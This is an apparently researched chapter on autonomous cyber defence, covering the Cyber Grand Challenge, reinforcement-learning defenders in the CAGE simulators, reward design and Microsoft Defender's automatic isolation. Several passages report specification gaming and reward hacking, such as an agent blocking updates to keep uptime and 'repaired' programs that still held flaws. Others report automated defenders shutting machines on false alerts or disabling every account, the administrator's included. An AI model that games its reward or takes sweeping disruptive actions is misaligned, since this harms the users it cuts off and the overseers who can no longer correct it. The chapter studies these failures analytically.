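Take a service with ten rounds left, and a machine that has no attack of its own for it. If the machine leaves the service alone and no rival breaks in, it earns:

10 × (100 × 1 × 2 × 1) = 2,000 points

Suppose that it installs a repair that stops every attack but brings availability down to 0.95. It earns nothing in the first round and 190 points in each of the other nine:

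0 + 9 × (100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1) = 1,710 points

The repair has lost the machine 290 points. If a rival would otherwise have broken in every round, leaving the service alone would have earned only 1,000 points, so the repair gains 710. The machine should therefore repair the service only if it estimates the chance of such an attack to be above 29%. If the repair doesn't reduce speed or function, the threshold is 20%.

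In the final, rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. At that rate, a machine with no other information would have gained slightly from the perfect repair in this example and lost from the slower repair.

The longer a service stayed in play, the more time a repair had to make up for the points it lost in downtime. Using DARPA's data, fuzyll (2016) calculated in *the only winning move* that a machine that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500. The same data imply that a service stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. If a machine had repaired all 82 services once, at the first opportunity, and stopped every attack, it would have lost about 16,400 points in downtime and could have earned at most 268,000 without attacking anyone. To beat the idle machine, it would have had to keep the repaired services at an average availability of about 96.5%, which left very little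 room for bad repairs.

### Four ways to decide on a repair

Mechanical Phish repaired nearly every service because its builders expected rivals to break into about 70% of them. The team had settled on this strategy a few hours before the start (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). It was a good choice under that assumption, but the assumption was wrong, and nobody could correct it once the game had begun. The machine acted on its builders' mistake all day, a clear case of what McFarland calls control applied in advance.

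The repairs also did more damage than the team had expected. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it too much, so the team dropped its checks on speed and function. On the day, Mechanical Phish produced repairs for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because the program no longer worked and 7 because it was too slow. A timing error also made it submit some repairs more than once. Team Shellphish put the loss from downtime alone at about 17,000 points, and recalculated the machine's score under other strategies:

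| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair almost everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Repair a service only after attacking rivals' copies of it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

The last figure is lower than fuzyll's because Shellphish assumed that an attack that worked once would keep working. Both calculations also assume that the rivals would have behaved the same way. Some may have held back attacks that the existing repairs would have stopped. If so, a machine without repairs would have done worse than either figure suggests.

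The winning machine, Mayhem, repaired more selectively. ForAllSecure, the company that built it, programmed it to look for signs that an attack was under way or likely, such as a flaw that Mayhem found within seconds and its rivals would probably find too. Mayhem prepared several repairs for a service, tested them and compared the results. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that keeping the flawed original could be the better choice once a repair's overhead passed 5%. By Shellphish's count, Mayhem repaired only ten programs, although it was also out of action for much of the day.

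Price and colleagues describe one machine that generally waited for signs of a break-in before replacing a service, and then never changed that service again, even when the replacement had stopped working. At the last minute, its team had removed the logic for responding to poor availability. Another machine replaced half of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them, and usually responded to a bad result by replacing the service again, which caused more downtime.

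Price and colleagues think that a machine should ideally have detected each successful attack and repaired the service at that point. That would have scored well, but Shellphish found attacks very hard to detect. Shellphish's best alternative doesn't require detecting them. It uses the machine's own success as a clue, because if the machine could break into a program, others probably could too.

### Damage beyond the repaired service

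In round 39, Mechanical Phish repaired one service, and in the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other repaired services collapsed. The machine was programmed to restore the original program when a repaired one performed poorly, so it reversed all of those repairs. Each reversal caused another round of downtime and removed whatever protection the repair had given. Mechanical Phish scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in rounds 40 to 42, while an idle machine would have scored 2,900 in each.

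The rule was reasonable when only one service was slow. It failed because the services shared a computer and the machine treated each service's slowdown as evidence that its own repair was at fault. Price and colleagues found the same mistake in a machine that withdrew repairs from healthy services because an unrelated one was using too much processor time. This is the error described in the first section, in which a defender mistakes the effects of its own action for a new problem and responds again. A security product that wrongly isolates a shared server could start a similar cycle of responses.

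Noise in the measurements made such errors more likely. In each service's first round, before anyone could have repaired it, every machine was running the same program and should have had the same availability. Yet average availability ranged from 0.982, for Mechanical Phish, to 0.999. That difference is about half of the 3.5% loss that a machine repairing everything could tolerate.

Mechanical Phish's repaired programs contained code meant to stop rivals from analysing them, and this code froze the system DARPA was using to display the contest. The code didn't distinguish between a rival studying the program and an organiser with a good reason to run it.

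The scoring also led to some specification gaming. DARPA wanted repairs that corrected the particular flaw, so it penalised extra time and memory use to discourage general protections wrapped around the whole program. But the test programs were so small that even a modest repair could increase their resource use by a large percentage. To compensate, the organisers padded each program with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams learned to remove the padding and use the freed time and memory for general protections. Many "repaired" programs used fewer resources than the originals, and some still contained the flaw.

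### Mayhem stops playing

About halfway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting repairs and attacks. Members of its team describe the failure in Vamosi's podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. They noticed that Mayhem had sent no network traffic in a round, although they had programmed it to send something every round, even a useless attack to distract its rivals. The servers were still drawing plenty of power. The team asked to reboot them, but DARPA found no fault in its own equipment and refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, explained that full autonomy "sometimes" means that "autonomous systems fail".

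Nobody established the cause. The team heard that Mayhem was sending answers for rounds that had already ended, which DARPA's system rejected. Mayhem seems to have fallen further and further behind because it received data faster than it could process them. A failing disk in its main database may have started the trouble. One team member pointed out that Mayhem had never played a complete game of that length. DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about half an hour, or five rounds, so a fault that took hours to develop could easily go undetected.

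Mayhem still won, with 270,042 points to 262,036 for the runner-up, Xandra. It had broken into ten services in the first 49 rounds, and fuzyll's table puts it about 9,500 points ahead of Xandra after round 49. From then on it earned 125,028 points, almost the same as the 125,300 that an idle machine would have earned. Xandra, which was working throughout, earned only about 1,500 more than Mayhem over those later rounds. According to *Xandra*, its developers' paper, it was the best of the seven machines at preventing attacks and second best at keeping services available. Even so, it scored only slightly more than it would have by leaving the programs alone, because rivals rarely broke in and each repair took a service down.

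The refused reboot seems to be an exception to Kott's argument that a person who steps in will probably do harm. Mayhem's builders could see that it had stopped communicating, and they expected it to reconnect by itself after a restart. They did not need to outthink it or follow its analysis of any program. A reboot might not have fixed the fault, but trying one seems to have carried little risk.

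### What the rules left out

The services ran on a specially built operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. The programs could not store files, so a bad repair could not corrupt a database, and a machine could always restore the original program. No hospital or payroll system depended on the result. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, note that the methods were closely tied to the contest's specifications and did not carry over to varied software and networks.

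The rules also set the penalty for each kind of harm. A service lost its whole score for a round of downtime and half for a break-in, and scoring started afresh in the next round. In a real network, an intruder may steal data that nobody can get back or use one machine to reach the next, whereas a few minutes of downtime at night may do almost no harm. Real services also run for years, so a single interruption matters far less than it did over 17 rounds, though a permanent loss of speed matters just as much. The finding that doing nothing worked nearly as well as active defence therefore applies to this contest and shouldn't guide anyone who runs a server.

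In the qualifying round, the organisers tested every repair with attacks of their own. They dropped these attacks from the final because most would probably have failed once a machine had replaced the program, though Price and colleagues write that keeping them might have given the machines more reason to defend their services. fuzyll defends the design and blames the weakness of the machines. The machines were weaker than good human players. Mayhem entered the annual human tournament straight afterwards and came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555.

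### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Team Atlanta won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. Together the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

These systems worked on source code and sent their answers to the organisers. The scoring guide for the final (AIxCC, 2025) provides for budgets for large language models and for three kinds of submission: proofs that a flaw exists, patches, and responses to reports from code-analysis software. The systems had no live service to take offline and no rivals attacking them, so a bad patch could lose points but not interrupt anyone's work. That risk arises later, when the software's maintainers accept a patch and administrators install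 it, and both can test it first.

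## Learning defenders in the CAGE simulated networks

DARPA's machines followed strategies that their programmers had chosen, and the learning function in NATO's AICA prototype was empty. Other researchers have tried to train defenders to find their own strategies, mainly through reinforcement learning. They most often test these defenders in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), a series of public challenges from the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The challenges run in CybORG, a simulator in which programs attack and defend a network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender trained this way that protects a production network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

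### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct decisions. At each step the policy picks an action, and the environment, here a simulated network, returns a new observation and a reward. A complete run, often of a fixed number of steps, is an episode. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

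The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, a common setting, a penalty 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The policy is usually a neural network, which uses thousands of adjustable numbers to turn an observation into a probability for each action. These numbers start out random, so the defender initially acts at random. The training program plays a batch of episodes and compares the return that followed each action with the return that a second network had predicted. It then adjusts the numbers so that, in similar situations, actions that turned out better than predicted become slightly more likely and those that turned out worse become less likely. Most CAGE entrants used a version of this method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one batch can change the policy.

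Learning which actions work takes a lot of practice, because a quiet period after an action may be due to luck. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained a defender on two million simulated steps. Each step took 30 seconds on the more realistic network where they later tested it, so the same training there would have taken almost two years. An attacker would also have had to break in repeatedly while the defender made its early mistakes.

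### CAGE 2 and its penalties

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second CAGE challenge, which simulates a factory's network of 13 computers. Five belong to ordinary users, three are servers that support them, and one is the defender's own machine. The other four, an operational server and three hosts, keep the factory running.

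The attacker starts each episode with full control of one user's computer, and the defender can never remove it from there. To take over another machine, the attacker must find it, learn what services it runs, exploit a flaw to get in, and then raise its own privileges to full control. The attacker's goal is to disrupt the operational server.

The defender observes 52 ones and zeros, four for each computer, and has 145 possible actions. Two actions, sleeping and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from applying any of 11 operations to any of the 13 computers. The defender can analyse a computer, remove malicious programs from it, restore it to a clean state, or set up one of eight decoys on it, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. Once the attacker has full control of a computer, removal fails and only restoring works.

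The organisers wrote three attackers. B-line is given the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone.

The reward is never positive, so a perfect score is zero. At each step it is:

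reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × D

H is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker fully controls, and the formula subtracts one for the machine the attacker starts with. S is the number of servers the attacker fully controls. R is 1 if the defender restored a machine during the step, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The following invented episode is faster than a real one, where an attacker needs several steps to take each machine. It also assumes that restoring takes effect before the step is scored.

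| Step | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker holds only its starting machine | 0 |
| 2 | It takes a second user's computer | −0.1 |
| 3 | It takes a server | −1.1 |
| 4 | The defender analyses the server | −1.1 |
| 5 | The defender restores the server | −1.1 |
| 6 | Nothing changes | −0.1 |

The total is −3.5. Without the restore it would have been −4.5, and the gap would have grown by a point with every further step. Restoring the user's computer is harder to justify, because it lowers the score by 1 point and saves only 0.1 per step. It improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps or used the computer to reach something more valuable. The defender loses 11 points for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, 10 for the disruption and 1 for the attacker's control of the server.

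Entrants submitted 18 defenders. Over 100 steps, the smallest loss was about 11 points against B-line and about 17 against Meander. Nearly all the defenders lost no points against Sleep. The leading entries used quite different strategies, with some relying on decoys and one on finding and removing the attacker early. The most successful designs trained a separate specialist for each attacker and added a selector that used the observations to identify the likely attacker and activate the matching specialist.

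### Five defenders in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 replaced the single defender with five, each protecting its own part of a larger network whose size and layout change every episode. The defenders share one score, but each observes only its own part and can send the others only eight bits per step. Simulated users work on the network and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The team loses points when users cannot do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Defenders can also block traffic between zones, but this may cut off legitimate users. Actions now take time, and restoring a machine, for example, occupies a defender for five steps.

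In the contest, hand-written rules did better than learned defenders. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) report in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their entry, KEEP, was the best of the learned defenders and came fifth overall. KEEP's published score is −193.68, and that of another learned defender, H-MARL Expert, is −129.53. Rice and colleagues reran both and got similar averages. They also found that two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 episodes could differ by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard. The runs differ because the official test does not fix the random draws that the policy uses to pick its actions.

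Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested language models as defenders in the same simulator. Against a range of attackers, a team of five learned defenders based on KEEP scored −493 on average, while a team of five defenders running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547. The language models also took about 100 times as long. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting services, they scored worse than a team that did nothing.

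The comparison favoured the learned defenders, which had practised in the simulator with its reward. Castro and colleagues told the language models nothing about the scoring, because they wanted to see how the models would reason about a real network. They also left out the option to sleep. CAGE 4 discards any order that reaches a defender while it is busy, so some of the language models' choices probably never took effect. The models also made mistakes of their own, such as attributing a warning to the wrong teammate. They avoided restoring machines, perhaps because the prompt warned that this would interrupt users. Each test had only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when new. The result is therefore weak evidence of what current models could do with proper instructions.

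### Rewards that omit or misprice a harm

The CAGE 2 scoring formula deducts one point for restoring a machine, whether it is a clerk's laptop or the server that runs the factory. It has no penalty for data theft itself. Castro and colleagues similarly criticise CAGE 4 for mainly penalising lost availability, even though many real intruders leave services running. A defender could still score well after letting an intruder copy every file without disrupting services.

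Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that such gaps can lead to reward hacking, their term for specification gaming in a trained policy. The agent that blocked security updates to preserve uptime made this kind of error. Training makes the problem worse because it searches through millions of attempts for whatever the reward does not penalise.

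Adding more penalties is the obvious remedy, but someone then has to decide how large each should be. The rewards supplied with Yawning Titan, a simple British simulator, subtract 10 points for isolating a machine and 8 for adding a decoy machine, and add half a point for doing nothing. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found no clear justification for these amounts, so they tested whether a simpler reward would work better. One of their rewards gave the defender a point for every step in which no machine was compromised, and nothing otherwise. They trained 25 policies with each reward and counted the compromised machines, including any that the attacker took and lost within a single step, which ordinary scores do not count.

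In Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, defenders trained with the simple reward had an average of 2.7 machines compromised, compared with 6.2 for those trained with a reward that penalized many different actions. Defenders did worst, at 10.3, with a reward that only subtracted a point when every machine was compromised. As a defender improves, it rarely receives that penalty, so it has little left to learn from.

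The results in CAGE 2, against B-line over 100 steps, were closer:

| Average per episode | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Attacker's privileged access to that server (count) | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Attacker's privileged access to other servers' subnet (count) | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Attacker's privileged access to users' computers (count) | 4.20 | 20.64 |
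| Restores | 85.58 | 66.33 |

The defender trained with the simple reward kept the attacker mostly among the users' computers, where it can do the least harm, and Bates and colleagues consider this policy better aligned with the purpose of network security. But it also allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, the event the organisers penalised most heavily, as the defender trained with the standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, it left about three machines compromised, compared with two for the standard reward.

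The comparison may also have been unfair to the standard reward. A defender loses one point per restore, so 86 restores would lose it 86 points, yet the best contest entries lost only about 11 points in total against the same attacker. The policies trained on the standard reward were evidently far from the best possible under that reward. Bates and colleagues did not tune their training settings, so their results may show that the simple reward is easier to learn from rather than that it describes the goal better.

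A simple reward can also omit a harm. In one version of the Yawning Titan tests, the attacker always moved first, and the policies trained on the simple reward restored a machine in all 100 steps. This kept the number of compromised machines as low as possible, and the reward did not penalise restoring. On an office network, restoring machines this often would cause constant interruptions.

Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, although the reward tables in the official guide omit this penalty. The penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL in their tests. Most of the apparent difference in skill therefore comes from how often each defender restores machines.

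The penalty also distorted an experiment on supervision. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could see where the attacker was and ordered defenders to restore those machines. The simulator silently discarded orders sent to a busy defender but still applied the penalty. With H-MARL, the supervisor's orders improved the rest of the score by about 22 points per episode but added 46 points in penalties, so supervision appeared to do harm. The apparent harm disappeared when the supervisor waited until each defender was free. Tests of Kott's claim that intervention tends to hurt need to account for this, because a flaw in how orders are delivered can make useful orders appear harmful.

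### A policy tied to one network

Many learned defenders receive a description of the network as a fixed-length list of numbers. The first few numbers always describe the first computer, the next few describe the second, and so on. The policy learns what to do about each position in the list. If someone adds a laptop, the list has no place for it, and the developers have to train the policy again.

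Changing the order in which computers are listed can ruin a learned defender's policy. King and colleagues trained a policy in CAGE 2 that scored about −57 across the standard tests. When they shuffled the order of the computers without changing the network, its score fell to −1,951, close to the −1,999 scored by random actions.

A learned defender can also fail when the attacker's timing changes. King and colleagues slowed B-line and Meander by having them do nothing on about half their turns. This should have made them easier to defend against, but the losses of the leading CAGE 2 entry grew roughly twentyfold in the worst case because its selector misclassified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong specialist. The specialists had learned to counter two particular scripts, and a human attacker who paused between actions would have matched neither.

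King and colleagues addressed this by describing the network as a graph, with computers as nodes and connections as edges. The policy uses the same learned numbers to process every node, takes account of the node's neighbours, and scores each possible action on it. It therefore can't learn a rule specific to "computer seven", and a new laptop simply adds a node. On the original CAGE 2 network, the policy scored −60, slightly worse than the contest leaders' −55. But shuffling the computers changed its score by less than 2%, and it could defend networks with added or missing machines without retraining. Its performance still dropped when they added eight users' computers at once.

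This is good evidence that a better description of the network removes one cause of failure. It is weaker evidence about how defenders handle new attackers, because a slower version of a familiar script still uses familiar techniques. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) had already identified the related problem that a CAGE defender must act without being told which attacker it faces. On a real network, it may face an attacker that nobody included in its training.

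### Cleaner information than a real network gives

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when an agent moves from a simulator to a real network. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, attribute it both to how simulators imitate the network, its users and its attackers, and to how developers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Participants complained in particular about "magic" observations, such as a number indicating whether a host is compromised. A simulator can look this up, but a real defender has to infer it from logs and alerts.

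Having the attacker and defender take turns is another simplification. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues tried a random order of moves, which sometimes let the attacker act twice before the defender could respond. The average number of compromised machines rose from about 4 or 5 to 13 with the more complicated reward, and from less than 1 to 4.5 with their best simple reward.

Nyberg and colleagues measured how defenders perform when their information gets worse. They trained graph-based defenders in a simulator, then ran them on a cyber range of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker worked for two hours while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Each defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Penalties accumulated for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender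 took out of service. One defender had trained on perfect alerts, and another on alerts with a 1% rate of both false alarms and missed detections. Five people experienced in log analysis did the same job for comparison.

| Average cost (lower is better) | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker that explored |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
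| Trained on imperfect alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained on perfect alerts did worst against both attackers. It was good at stopping them, but it treated every alert as genuine, and the real false-alert rate was about 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity. Against the attacker on the direct route, 89% of the defender's penalty came from its own shutdowns and blocks. A little training with false alerts more than halved the penalty against this attacker, but it was still twice the penalty for leaving the network alone.

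As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, how well doing nothing works depends on how outcomes are scored. Nyberg and colleagues gave availability a high value, and this attacker took few important machines. Against the exploring attacker, the better-trained defender did better than doing nothing. The five human participants did well against both attackers, mainly because they recognised false alerts, but five is too few for a precise comparison.

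Training on a realistic network from the start, as *FOE-Dreamer* does, avoids part of the gap between simulated and real networks. *FOE-Dreamer* cites earlier experiments in which as few as 66% of attempts succeeded after a move from simulation to a more realistic network. Its own network still has artificial users and attackers.

### What the UK programme found

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2021, aimed to cross this gap in stages. Its teams built training environments ranging from the very abstract Yawning Titan to real machines.

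Early results were encouraging. In a basic simulator, a learned defender beat an expert's hand-written rules in about half the cases and coped with a configuration mistake that the rules missed. In a simulation of a ship's propulsion and cooling controls, a single defender rarely won, but cooperating defenders won more than 95% of the time, even when a quarter of the alerts never arrived.

One team then moved to physical equipment (a small robot, sensors and ordinary computers) and ran a real attack against it. The learned defender blocked the connections the attacker was using and left the rest of each machine's traffic alone. A cautious human might choose the same sort of limited containment, but one attack is too few to tell how often the defender would choose well.

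By 2024, the largest network that the programme's defenders had protected contained about 20 machines, and the programme's researchers still listed realistic false alerts among the problems to solve. The ship defenders had coped with missing alerts, but the damage on the Swedish range came from false alerts. Hicks and colleagues report that a later attempt to move a defender from one of the programme's simulators to its most realistic system had some success but required extensive engineering to handle differences between the two.

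### Frozen or still learning

A policy that keeps learning after deployment will differ from the version that was tested, but a frozen policy gradually goes out of date as the organisation replaces machines and attackers change their methods. A slower attacker caused trouble in CAGE 2, which suggests that even a small change can make a policy less effective. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studied the field with the Alan Turing Institute, therefore lists the ability to adapt to new threats among the requirements for a trustworthy defender.

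Retraining with the same method can produce policies that perform differently. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a corrected version of its published method, changing only the random starting conditions. One policy matched the original's score of about −191, but the worst scored −317. Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. In all four of their comparisons, a variant that ignored whether defenders were busy led after 100 updates but was behind after 200.

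Testing every update on a realistic network would be slow. On the Swedish range, each episode took two hours, after half an hour for the network to settle. Rice and colleagues ran a hundred episodes for each comparison in their much faster simulator. The same number would take more than ten days on one copy of the range. A policy that changed every night would therefore change again long before its tests finished, unless the organisation ran many copies at once.

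A more practical arrangement is to keep the working policy frozen, train a copy separately, and replace the old version only after the copy passes its tests. The old policy still becomes outdated in the meantime, but staff know which version is running and can restore the old one if the new one causes problems. Graph-based policies help because adding a laptop to the network no longer requires retraining, although a new method of attack may.

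Fixed rules outside the policy, like those the risk chapter in Kott's book proposes, still hold after an update, but they can't ensure that the updated policy will recognise an intruder as well as the old one did.

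## Products that isolate machines automatically

The learned defenders in CAGE have run only in simulators and on test networks, but companies already sell software that disconnects computers and suspends accounts without human approval. One example is Microsoft Defender, which protects an organisation's computers, accounts and email. Its automatic attack disruption feature stops attacks in progress.

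According to Microsoft's overview of the feature, Defender first gathers signals from computers, user accounts, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications, and joins those that seem to belong to one attack into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using, and finally cuts them off. Defender uses several kinds of machine-learning model for the analysis, including neural networks and small language models. Microsoft retrains and updates these models, so the product's behaviour can change without any action by the customer.

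| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Other protected computers refuse to communicate with the suspect machine |
| Isolate device (in preview from May 2026) | The suspect machine blocks nearly all its own traffic, but keeps its link to Microsoft's security service |
| Contain user | Protected computers restrict the account's logins, file access and connections, but the account itself stays active |
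| Disable user | The organisation's directory suspends the account |

trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, an unsigned blog post that quotes Microsoft's documentation, sets out the difference between the two device actions. Containment works even if the suspect machine doesn't run Defender, because its neighbours do the blocking. Isolation needs Defender on the machine itself, and Microsoft limits the automatic version to employees' workstations.

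Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose to isolate the computer, and another 26 seconds to isolate it. Microsoft saw no malicious activity on the computer afterwards.

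Microsoft published this case to promote the feature, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done next. Most of the 128 seconds was spent weighing evidence, so an analyst who was already watching might have approved the isolation about as quickly, but a small team can't watch all night. Microsoft calls the two engines independent, but both were analysing the same activity on the same machine, so a legitimate script that resembled an attack might have set off both.

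### Exempting machines and undoing mistakes

An administrator can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic responses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. For each group of devices, the administrator chooses one of five levels of automation. The highest lets Defender act alone, and the lowest switches off automatic responses. The three in between require a person to approve some or all changes to files. To opt out of attack disruption altogether, a customer has to open a support case. Microsoft advises against exemptions and opting out because they weaken the protection.

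Undoing an action is simple in principle. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff can click the label on any contained machine or suspended account and release it. Isolation also ends automatically after a set time.

According to trackr.live, if a laptop is offline when Defender orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so a laptop closed on Friday evening may lose its connection on Monday morning. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with Microsoft's service once isolated, so a command to release it early might not reach it.

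### Axelsson's calculation

Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions. It defines confidence as precision, the share of a detector's positive results that are correct. That share depends heavily on how common attacks are, as with the two-o'clock alert in the first section.

Axelsson (1999) recalls in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that researchers in 1988 were already hoping for detectors that could be trusted to respond to intrusions unsupervised, and adds that much research still remained to be done. The fuller version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical office with a few tens of workstations that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. If ten records make one event,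 2 of the office's 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

The probability that an event is an intrusion, P(I), is therefore 0.00002. With A standing for an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate, the share of intrusions that raise an alarm, and P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that do. Suppose that a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for only 1 harmless event in 100,000:

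P(I | A) = (0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 2/3

The office gets about two real alarms and one false alarm a day. A third of the alarms are wrong, although the detector handles 99.999% of harmless events correctly. Axelsson's figures for three detectors are:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
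| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing three in ten intrusions hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but a higher false-alarm rate sharply reduces it. Axelsson feared that the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

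When an alarm automatically disconnects a computer, people can't ignore it, even if it is false. In an office with 30 workstations, if every alarm isolated one of them, one false alarm a day would cut off each employee about once a month. At 100 false alarms a day, the office could not function. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that use waiting times, while Defender looks for several related signals before it acts.

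In Axelsson's office, a detector with a 70% detection rate would reach 99% precision only if it raised no more than one false alarm every 71 days, or about one per seven million events. If the same detector protected a similar office with one intrusion a month, false alarms would be just as frequent but true alarms much rarer, and precision would fall to 62%. Microsoft bases its 99% figure on its own production data and does not publish how it varies between customers. Precision could be much lower for an organisation that intruders rarely enter.

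Real alert streams contain even more noise. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre (the team and systems that watch an organisation's network and respond to alerts) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% came from activity that matched a detection rule correctly but had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate rule would not remove that last group, because recognising it requires information about the business. Automatic containment is practical only for the small fraction of alerts with much stronger evidence.

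### What a precision figure leaves out

Microsoft uses machine learning and its own experts to judge which of its detections were correct. It doesn't publish the number of containment actions, so outsiders can't convert the 1% error rate the standard allows into a number of wrongly isolated machines. If Defender took a hypothetical 100,000 such actions in a year, 1,000 could be wrong without breaching the standard.

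Precision also does not count missed attacks. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used an automated product from their employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, to attack a test network of eight computers protected by Defender. Defender's automatic containment focused almost entirely on one account, the one from which the attacker first spread. It did not contain other accounts that the attacker used, including administrators' accounts.

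In the same tests, the number of blocks from automatic containment rose from 111 to 991 in two days, although nobody changed any settings. Prinos and Brush could not see the logic behind individual decisions, but alerts left over from earlier attacks probably contributed to the rise, because blocks became much rarer after the researchers began clearing those alerts between tests. Both figures are counts of blocked attempts, and one decision to contain an account can produce hundreds of them. Even so, testing Defender on the first day would have given a customer a poor idea of what it would do on the third.

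A simpler blocking rule, which the researchers' own software had switched on, did worse. It was meant to stop the theft of stored login details, but ordinary Windows and cloud-management processes triggered it at least 42 of the 55 times it fired. This is a good reason for Microsoft to require stronger evidence before isolating a whole machine.

Correct detections can also cause trouble. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a case from a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In spring 2025 an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts thought an attacker was spreading through the network, and called in senior managers before they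 found out that Defender was responsible.

Enriquez then simulated an attacker using several accounts on a test network with 18 users. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's login system. Each decision may have been correct by Microsoft's measure, since the accounts did show signs of attack, but disabling them all at once caused the damage. An attacker could provoke this response to lock out the people who would otherwise stop the attack. It would help to limit how many accounts the software may disable without approval, much like *ADAPTD*'s blocking budget, and to keep an emergency administrator account that the software can't disable.

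Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and choose exemptions carefully. But exemptions can accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how security staff deal with false alerts by permanently narrowing the rules that produce them. If staff treat wrongful isolations the same way, they will gradually exempt more machines, and the feature will not respond automatically to an intruder on any of them.

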